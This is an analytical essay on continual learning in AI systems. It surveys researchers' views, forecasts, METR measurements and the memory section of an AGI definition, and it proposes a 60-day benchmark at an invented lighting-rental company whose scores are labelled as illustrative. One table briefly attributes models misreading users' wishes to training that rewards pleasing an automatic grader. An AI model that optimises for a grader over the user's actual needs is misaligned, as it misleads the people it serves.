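Some researchers treat learning as the core of intelligence. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that large language models are a dead end. According to Patel's introduction to the interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton thinks models can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however much labs scale them up. The new architecture will make a special training phase unnecessary, because the system will learn as it goes, like any animal.

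Sutton has since acted on this view by starting a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, as Nichols (2026) reported in July in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their main premise, the "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model of it is an approximation, which the agent has to keep correcting. Sutton estimates that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, his method of resetting idle units. Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power the human brain uses.

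The big world hypothesis is hard to deny, but it shows only that an agent needs fresh information. An assistant can correct outdated information without changing its weights, for example by looking up today's exchange rate. To make the case for a new architecture, Sutton and Javed also have to show that lookup can't supply something important, such as a better way of perceiving a situation or a skill that gets faster with use.

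The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports a different argument that Sutton made in June 2026. He said that generative AI is good at imitation but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. The theorems that followed in the autumn refute his conclusion about discovery, at least for mathematics. His claim about self-evaluation has held up better in fields without a proof to check.

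Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik start from how children and animals learn. Their 2026 paper, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, proposes a system that learns both by watching and by acting, with a third component that decides when to switch between the two. Engineers make those decisions for today's models. Bing Liu made the same complaint to Transformer, saying that every current approach, including Google's Nested Learning, relies on people to spoon-feed the model neatly packaged data.

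According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the missing ability is a major bottleneck. In their November 2025 conversation, he described superintelligence as a mind that can learn to do any job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all.

These positions depend partly on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is the ability to learn, a frozen model falls short no matter what else it can do. If it means an educated adult's range of abilities, a system without lasting memory also falls short, because lasting memory is one of those abilities. Neither definition settles whether that memory has to be stored in the model's weights.

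### The man who could not form new memories

Henry Molaison's case is a partial test of what intelligence looks like without lasting memory. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed a large part of the hippocampus and the surrounding tissue from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. From then on he could hold a conversation, but he forgot it soon after his attention moved elsewhere. His measured IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years after it.

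He could still learn some things. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although he didn't remember having done the task before. This ability helped him little in everyday life. Milner and colleagues reported in 1968 that after six months of weekday work at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, he couldn't describe the place, the work or the route. He lived with his parents, then with a relative, and finally in a nursing home, and he needed care until he died in 2008.

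Intelligence tests, like most AI benchmarks, consist of short, self-contained problems. They draw on what a person learned long ago and what he can keep in mind for a few minutes, and Molaison had both. His case shows that a mind can do well on such problems without forming new memories, and that a good score is a poor guide to whether it can hold a job. If intelligence is what these tests measure, it doesn't require forming new lasting memories, although competence over months does.

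Molaison's case doesn't show that a model's weights have to change. He kept the skills he practised but lost the record of events. A language model with external memory has the opposite problem, because it keeps the record but its network gains no skill. A notes file or database therefore provides what he lacked most. A model can also reread a million tokens of its own past before it answers, which he couldn't do. His dependence on others is evidence that a working life requires access to one's own history, but a machine might get that access in a way that no person can.

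### Why the gap might close or not matter

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances in AI into three sizes: ordinary research, "standard breakthroughs" such as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts such as the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adam Khoja also co-wrote, with Hendrycks and others, a definition of artificial general intelligence that scores a system on ten broad abilities. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research to supply nearly everything that GPT-5 lacked except continual learning, which they call the most uncertain of the gaps. They describe using long contexts to imitate it as a "capability contortion" that won't work over weeks or months. Even so, they think one standard breakthrough may be enough.

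Their reasons are that the leading companies now want to solve the problem and that promising ideas lie close to existing methods. They quote Amodei, who suggested in August 2025 that a lab could train a model specifically to learn from its context, or update its weights while it reads. Corporate interest is weak evidence, because researchers have been working on catastrophic forgetting since 1989. The second reason is stronger, because Google has since built the weight-updating idea into Hope. But Hope hasn't yet had the effect of the first reasoning models. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author of *Nested Learning*, how far the work went towards continual learning, he said that it might be enough, "but I doubt that", according to Transformer.

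Anthropic's researchers have sounded more confident. In August 2025, Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". In February 2026 he told Patel that models might not need it if they combined broad training with learning in a long context. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further in Transformer's article, saying that continued scaling alone will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

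Frequent retraining would fill part of the gap. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November. A model that is only months old has learned about most public changes, such as a new tax rule, but not about the client's euros, which don't belong in weights that everyone shares. So retraining suits public knowledge, and context suits private facts. The difficult cases are private skills that take months to build, like those of Patel's editors.

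AI could also help to find the missing method, though Patel considers this "super implausible". He says the labs are hoping that a system without a child's ability to learn will discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. The commenter who proposed the collective of copies answers this well, pointing out that AI agents don't need to learn like children to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If they speed up the usual research process, 5 to 15 years of remaining work might take 1 to 3.

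There is some evidence of such a speed-up. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If that pace applied to continual learning, the 5 to 10 years that Patel expected in December 2025 would shrink to 2.5 to 5. The doubling estimate is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

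Suppose, though, that the sceptics are right and human-level AI does need a new paradigm. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that it could still arrive soon. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In its simplest form,

chance of waiting longer than *s* years = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that something as important comes within the next three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. The table applies this rule to both advances Alexander considers. He gives the figures for 25% and 50%, and those for 75% follow from the same formula.

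| An advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than this because the number of researchers has grown fast and the labs already have enough computing power to scale up a new idea immediately. If scaling does stall, he expects the labs to try the alternatives they already have.

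This is a good argument against assuming that human-level AI is far away because it needs a new paradigm, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. The rule uses a single number and ignores what the next big advance would do, so a breakthrough could arrive on schedule and have nothing to do with learning. The rule also gives a one-in-four chance that an advance as big as the transformer takes longer than 27 years. Alexander is arguing about the risk from AI, where a 25% chance is enough to worry about, but a company deciding whether to hire trainees would need better odds.

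### Whether memory explains the failures of 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, around mid-2028.

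That would not necessarily make a model equal to an employee with six months' experience, because a task can take a long time without requiring long experience. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it compared people on real problems from its own software. Contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Familiarity with one company's code can therefore make a person about ten times faster, and a test that gives everyone an unfamiliar task doesn't measure that advantage.

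The difference may help to explain why results inside companies look worse. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than METR's trend suggests, and that the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than a benchmark. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while METR reports a task length of 27 hours at about the same success rate. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who already knows its systems, then by the ratio METR found, the same tasks would take a newcomer between 10 and 72 hours, a range that includes METR's figure. The two results may therefore describe roughly the same ability, with OpenAI timing tasks against an insider and METR against an outsider. If so, much of the shortfall in real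 work comes from missing local knowledge, as Patel would expect. This is only a conjecture, because METR's ratio comes from a handful of problems and OpenAI's tasks may also be harder to check.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results by hand. None met the standard for Epoch's staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. A contractor is skilled but lacks inside experience, so experience could account for the remaining gap between those models and Epoch's staff on that task.

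It can't account for all the faults Hong found. The table adds one from *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, where Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

| Fault | Could experience on the job fix it? | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing existing ideas | Partly, by showing what colleagues have already tried | Little originality outside checkable problems |
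| Relying on a first attempt | A little, if criticism follows | Not checking and revising |
| Missing the key findings | Often, since importance depends on the readers | Poor judgement of importance |
| Preferring its own output to better human work | Hardly, since it can compare the two directly | Poor evaluation of its own work |
| Misreading what the user wants | Often, after a few corrections | Training that rewards pleasing an automatic grader |

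The model's preference for its own output is the fault that weak memory explains least, because both pieces of work are in its context. METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which seems to require little knowledge of a particular workplace, and according to Newsroom America the models did worse than people. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. That failure is more ambiguous, because a new employee might not know what METR finds useful either.

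These results suggest that weak judgement is a separate problem from weak memory, and possibly the deeper one. To learn from a week's work, a system has to identify which of its attempts were good. The playbook systems marked harmful lessons as helpful, and the forecasting agent on the sales task drew a new conclusion from every result. Both had a record of their experience but misjudged it. Greenblatt made this point beneath Patel's essay, where he named unreliable self-assessment as one of the two shortfalls. If he is right, better memory alone would help less than hoped, and better judgement would make the existing notes and databases much more useful.

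### Forecasts that are now due

Several people on both sides made dated forecasts, and some of the dates have arrived. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas's forecasts for 2026. Patel's June 2025 essay describes a forecast by Douglas and Bricken that by the end of 2026 a user would be able to tell an agent to do her taxes. The agent would search her email, shopping orders and messages, chase missing invoices, ask her about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Khoja and Hiscott cite Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" and another by Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei.

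| Forecast | Due | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas: continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | No published system meets it |
| Douglas: robotics improves much faster than people expect | 2026 | Supported in simulation by Fable 5.2's RoboDojo score |
| Douglas and Bricken: an agent that can do a user's taxes | End of 2026 | Doubtful; GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in September |
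| Patel: labs release something they call continual learning, and it counts as progress | 2026 | Partly right; new memory features and Google's research, but no product that updates weights for a user |
| Amodei: a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | As early as 2026 | Met in parts of mathematics, not in general office work |
| Clark: AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in many disciplines | End of 2026 or 2027 | Open |

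On the public evidence, Douglas was too early on continual learning. Douglas could claim success if "satisfying" means that a chatbot remembers its user and an agent keeps useful notes, but the results on the six jobs and from Google's sleep method fall well short of steady improvement at a job. A current model might do better on the six jobs, and Anthropic could have something it hasn't released.

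The remaining forecasts run from 2027 to the 2040s. Amodei's estimate of a "year or two" for continual learning ends in February 2028. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on his definition of AGI by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Patel gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gives the same odds that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn any white-collar job like a person, and in December 2025 he expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. Sutskever told him in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, put AGI about a decade away in October 2025, though he has also told people that continual learning is only "three or four or five" big papers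 away.

Some of these dates conflict less than they seem to, because the forecasters are predicting different events. Khoja's threshold is a score on a set of ability tests. Patel's 2032 date is for an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel as well as a human editor would. A model could meet Khoja's threshold in 2028 and not meet Patel's until 2032.

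## What a memory benchmark would have to show

Khoja's threshold comes from a scale he helped design, published in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The scale follows a widely used theory of human intelligence and divides the mental abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage. A system that scores above 95 must have more than half of the memory points, so Khoja's forecast assumes a large improvement in memory. Nobody has built a comparable test for Patel's forecast of an AI that knows a job as well as someone with six months' experience.

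### Why GPT-5 scored zero

The memory battery has nine kinds of task in three groups.

| Kind of memory | Points | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Associative: linking unrelated things | 4 | Name the person behind a face or voice; follow a user's style rules unprompted; carry out a named procedure |
| Meaningful: keeping the gist | 3 | Answer questions about a 3,000-word story or a film; summarize last week's conversations |
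| Verbatim: exact reproduction | 3 | Repeat a phone number or a limerick; list a set of 10 to 20 words; redraw a diagram |

Under the rules in Appendix F of the paper, the tester presents the material in one session and asks about it in another, with external tools such as internet search turned off. Between sessions, the system usually has to go through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or a week's worth for style rules and some procedures. An empty gap would prove little, because a computer doesn't lose stored information by sitting idle.

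Only the task of remembering a set of words has a numerical pass mark. The system must list at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of what it lists must be right. For most of the other tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to judge for themselves and accept that their scores may differ.

GPT-4's zero is easy to explain, because the score is for the 2023 model, which came out before ChatGPT had a memory. GPT-5's zero is harder to explain. ChatGPT had been saving notes for 18 months when the paper appeared in October 2025, and the paper gives no marks for individual tasks, saying only that both models lack "appreciable" storage. Written notes could not have kept a face or a voice, and the ban on external tools may also have excluded ChatGPT's memory feature, although the appendix gives internet search as its only example. A strict grader would also fail a system that followed preferences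 only about half the time in OpenAI's own tests that year, though a lenient one might have given GPT-5 a point or two for the phone number and the style rules. The zero therefore seems to mean that GPT-5 had no reliable, general memory, not that ChatGPT kept nothing.

Many adults would fail some of these tasks too. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who had studied a short passage twice recalled 54% of its ideas two days later. Few people would recall 18 of 20 words two days after seeing them once. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a full score means mastering everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

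The total also depends on how one combines the areas. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so strength in mathematics can make up for having no memory. The blog post *Continual Learning* mentions a proposal to replace this simple average with a measure that accounts for how abilities depend on one another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would reduce GPT-5's total from 57 to 0 because its memory score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system with 90 points and no memory would still have a form of "amnesia".

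There seems to be no published memory score for a newer model. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, has a dashboard that tracks progress towards AGI by this definition, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, after Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the abilities involved. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he gave no new score. The memory score of zero is over a year old and predates ChatGPT's current memory, which would probably earn some points on the text tasks.

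### Capability contortions and the notebook objection

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a workaround in which a system's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. In their two examples about memory, a developer may use a huge context window in place of lasting storage, or a search tool in place of reliable recall. They say long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. They also argue that search can fetch facts but can't replace a memory that develops with experience. Anyone who mistakes such workarounds for the real ability will expect AGI too soon.

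One reply is that people use notebooks too. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known version of this argument in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. He uses the notebook as readily as other people use their memories and trusts it as much, so Clark and Chalmers counted it as part of his mind.

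We can test the comparison by taking the notebook away from both. An experienced employee would forget some clients' preferences but would still know how to prepare an invoice, spot an odd request and calm an angry customer. An agent with fixed weights would perform as it did on its first day, much like the simulated-island agent that lost its notes on the rock trick. So the agent's competence depends much more on notes than the employee's does.

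But employers let people use notes, so a system's reliance on them matters only if it affects the quality or cost of the work. It could do so if nothing in a request points to the right note, if the skill is hard to put into words, or if rereading the notes is too expensive. If a system with notes did a job as well as experienced people for months, at a similar cost, it would make little sense to call its ability an illusion. Whether a workaround fails at scale is an empirical question, and cheaper caches have already weakened the argument from cost.

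### Nine requirements

A benchmark that could answer the question would have to meet nine requirements, each of which rules out a false conclusion.

1. The material must be absent from training. Otherwise a model may appear to learn what it already knew. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, recommend private test questions and an independent audit. Inventing the whole subject is safer still.

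2. The test must include real delays and many sessions, or a long context window can pass for lasting memory. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes feeding a system facts over several days and testing it the next day and a week later. The results form a forgetting curve, which can distinguish a small early loss from a steady decline.

3. The system must use what it knows without prompting. Testers who only ask direct questions may conclude that it will apply everything it can recite. Burnell and colleagues list this separately as prospective memory, the kind one needs to remember the milk on reaching the store. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the AGI definition for not stating whether prompted performance is enough.

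4. Some of the material must change. As long as nothing does, a system that can't let go of anything looks like one with an excellent memory. Burnell and colleagues count the removal of outdated information as an ability in its own right. The AGI definition's memory battery tests it only lightly, with facts such as a user's new weight or employer.

5. Lessons must transfer to new cases. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), every answer in LongMemEval is a fact that someone stated in the conversation, so that benchmark can't test for transfer. *Continual Learning* makes the same distinction between storing an experience and adapting because of it.

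6. Earlier skills must stay intact. A system that learns invoicing and loses its chemistry has exchanged one skill for another, and a test of invoicing alone would record only the gain.

7. Examples must be few. A thousand practice runs on each kind of complaint might produce a competent system, but this wouldn't show that it could learn from the handful a new employee sees. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, as *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out. The essay also questions whether learning to drive, solving a puzzle and settling into a job all draw on the same skill, so a benchmark should not assume that a system that learns one thing quickly will learn everything quickly.

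8. People and systems need equal budgets of time and money. Without a limit, a developer could run a hundred copies on every job and keep the best answer, and it would look like the benefit of experience.

9. People must do the same tasks. Without human results, nobody can tell whether the gains on *Continual Learning Bench* are poor. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI.

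### Whether notes and databases count

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how a product works and its parts may be hard to separate. They admit that the same model will then seem more intelligent inside better software, much as a person seems cleverer with a calculator. Some tools also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it is still an open question whether memory and tools can ever be made comparable between people and machines.

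A workable rule is to allow any store that the system fills from its own experience during the test, such as a notes file, a database or added weights. Human participants could likewise keep notebooks. Testers would exclude material that someone else prepared, unless the human participants get it too.

Testers should then publish results with and without the store, along with the cost of each. ARC Prize already does something similar for its games. With only its own notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098. With its private reasoning kept, it scored 98.6% at a cost of $17,332, using the same reasoning effort. The better memory also reduced the cost, which the scores alone would not have shown. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

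Publishing both results also guards against blaming a model when the test software deletes its reasoning, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same games. OpenAI says low scores with the same cause had misled it before on a public benchmark.

Even a careful behavioural test can't show where a system stores what it learns. If two assistants both start invoicing in francs in June, one may have rewritten a note and the other may have updated its weights. A tester with access to the notes could delete them to see whether the first assistant depends on them, but a company could update a hosted model's weights overnight without anyone outside noticing. The difference matters for privacy and safety because a person can read and delete a note. A behavioural benchmark can therefore establish whether a system learns on the job, but not whether it is safe to let the system do so.

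### What to expect from people

Research on memory suggests that the human scores would be far from perfect. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who founded the experimental study of memory, memorized lists of meaningless syllables and later measured how much faster he could relearn them:

savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time.

Hermann Ebbinghaus reported in 1885 that relearning lists of nonsense syllables took him 44% less time than learning them at first if he waited an hour, 34% less after a day, 25% less after six days and 21% less after a month, so most of the forgetting happened early. People remember meaningful material much better than syllables, but they will probably forget a client's account number two months later if it comes up only once, on the first day. A machine with a database should easily beat people at this, so a high score for exact recall doesn't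 show that it learns as they do.

Old knowledge also interferes with new knowledge. In 1957 Benton Underwood compared experiments in which people learned a list of words and tried to recall it a day later. Those who had learned no earlier lists remembered about 75%, while those who had learned many remembered about 25%. So after a rule changes, experienced employees will make mistakes that a newcomer wouldn't, much as the AI agents with outdated experience did.

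People often fail to apply a lesson unprompted, too. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. About 10% thought of sending several weak rays from different directions. That rose to about 30% among students who had just read a story about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress along several roads, and to about 75% when the researchers told them the story might help. A machine that misses a useful parallel may therefore still match human performance.

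Skill improves quickly at first and then more slowly. In many tasks, each doubling of practice reduces the time needed by roughly the same percentage. Suppose the reduction is 20%, and an employee who handles 25 jobs a day needs ten minutes to enter a booking at the end of her first day. By day 30 she has done 750 jobs, which is nearly five doublings, and needs about 3.3 minutes. By day 60 she has done 1,500, only one more doubling, and needs about 2.7. Most of her improvement comes in the first half, so a system that gains little between days 30 and 60 may be learning as a person would. Averages can mislead because one person may improve suddenly in the second week and another in the fifth, so a benchmark should show each learner's curve as well as the average.

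### Sixty days at an invented company

One design that would meet the nine requirements uses an invented company, Ostrell Lighting, which rents stage lights to theatres in several countries. It has 400 rules about deposits, discounts, currencies, damage and delivery, and its own booking software, which has some quirks. For example, the software leaves the tax off a quote unless the user enters the country first. A short handbook covers half the rules. A newcomer has to work out the rest from past bookings, corrections and the software's behaviour.

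Forty people work there for 60 days, eight hours a day. At an assumed $25 an hour, each person costs $12,000 and the group costs $480,000. Every AI system gets the same $12,000 budget per run, with the same jobs and deadlines, so ten runs of one system would cost at most $120,000.

The spending limit is a real constraint. If the work produced text at a normal reading speed, the record after 480 hours would be about 9.6 million tokens. A system that reread everything so far before each of its 1,500 jobs would process about 7.2 billion tokens. At Fable 5's launch price, that would cost $72,000, six times the budget. If the company charged a tenth as much for text the model had already processed, the cost would fall to $7,200. The benchmark would therefore favour context, notes or weight updates according to what they cost at the time.

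Each learner handles 25 jobs a day, such as quotes, invoices, complaints and delivery plans. The next morning a supervisor comments on five of them, following a script so that the same mistake always gets the same comment. One comment in twenty is wrong, since real managers make mistakes. Learners can also ask the supervisor three questions a day, so they can find out what they don't know without waiting to be taught. Half of the learners get the jobs in a different order, because task order greatly affected some of the ACE playbooks.

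Forty of the rules change at noon on day 30. An email among the day's other messages announces 20 of the changes, and the other 20 show up only through corrections. The software also renames a field.

The surprise tests take place on the afternoon of day 1, the morning of day 30, just before the change, and day 60. The supervisor slips 100 test items into the ordinary work, 20 of each kind:

- Direct questions, such as which currency a theatre pays in.
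- Ordinary jobs that depend on a rule nobody mentions.
- New cases that call for a lesson from earlier ones. Suppose Ostrell has waived the deposit for three theatres, and their files show that they share an insurer. When a fourth theatre with the same insurer asks for a quote, the learner should waive the deposit again.
- Open-book cases, which are as hard as the new cases but come with every rule and fact they require.
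- General work that has nothing to do with Ostrell, to check that earlier skills are intact.

Each test uses fresh items, because being tested on something strengthens memory of it. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, students who studied a passage and then tried to recall it remembered 68% of it two days later, compared with 54% for those who studied it twice. If the company that makes an AI system allows it, researchers can instead test a copy of the system and then delete the copy.

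Each AI system also takes all the tests as a stateless baseline. Because a person's memory can't be wiped, the human baseline is 20 newcomers who take the day-60 test after an hour's introduction. Another 20 newcomers and a fresh copy of each AI system take the same test with notes written by the best of the experienced employees. These extra groups cost only $8,000 in wages, and they test Patel's claim that notes can't convey what practice teaches.

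The table shows what three kinds of system might score. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Percent correct | People | System that only recalls | System that learns but can't revise | System that matches people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: new cases | 30 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Day 30: direct questions | 70 | 96 | 85 | 90 |
| Day 30: new cases | 62 | 47 | 66 | 64 |
| Day 60: new cases, unchanged rules | 72 | 49 | 74 | 73 |
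| Day 60: new cases, changed rules | 65 | 46 | 21 | 67 |
| Day 60: open-book cases | 84 | 86 | 85 | 86 |
| General work, change since day 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The system that only recalls has the best score on direct questions and would look superhuman on a conventional memory benchmark. But it does hardly better on new cases on day 60 than on day 1. The system that can't revise looks as good as a person until the rules change. After that, it does much worse on the changed rules than it did on its first day, so it would score higher with no memory of the old versions.

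The system that matches people starts with an advantage because it knows more about business in general. If its stateless baseline is still 45 on day 60, its normalized gain on the unchanged rules is 28 / 55, or 51%. If newcomers score 30, the gain for people is 42 / 70, or 60%. By this measure, which would matter to a scientist studying how machines learn, the system learns less from the job than people do, although it performs just as well, which is what an employer would care about.

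If the standard deviation is 12 points among the 40 people and 8 points among a system's ten runs, the margin of error for the difference between their averages is about seven points, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The researchers would also need to invent a new company for each round, because details of the old one would eventually end up in training data. The Ostrell test also covers only one office job, so success on it would not show that a system could edit Patel's videos, let alone match Lyndon Johnson at politics.

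### Which results would settle the dispute

Showing that the gap is temporary would take more than one round of the test, because the claim is about how the gap changes over time. Suppose the researchers repeated the test every six months. The engineers would be right if the best systems came closer to people each time, on both changed and unchanged rules, while using improved versions of today's notes, databases and small weight updates. The copies that work from an expert's notes could give an earlier sign. If they matched experienced employees on day 60, the models could already use good notes and would only need to get better at writing them.

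Evidence for a barrier would show newer models doing better on day 1 and on open-book cases while their gain from experience stayed low. Raising the budget tenfold would improve their answers to direct questions and little else. Human newcomers with the expert's notes would also fall far short of experienced employees, which would support Patel's comparison with the saxophone. If systems that update their weights then closed the gap, the barrier would apply only to written notes. If they also failed over several generations of models, the case would be strong that learning on the job is an unsolved scientific problem. Even this wouldn't prove the problem permanent, since a new method could appear the following year.

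Either of two results would show that memory was never the obstacle. The first is that a system matches people who have worked at Ostrell for 60 days, even though its memory is wiped before each job and it is given only the handbook. Amodei's suggestion that broad training and a long context may be enough would then be right for this kind of work. This result would count only if human newcomers with the handbook did badly, because otherwise the job wouldn't require experience.

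A system may also fail even when it has all the information in front of it. Suppose it scores 53% on new cases and 55% on open-book cases, where people score 84%. Perfect memory would then raise its score by only about two points, and most of the gap with people would come from poor judgement.
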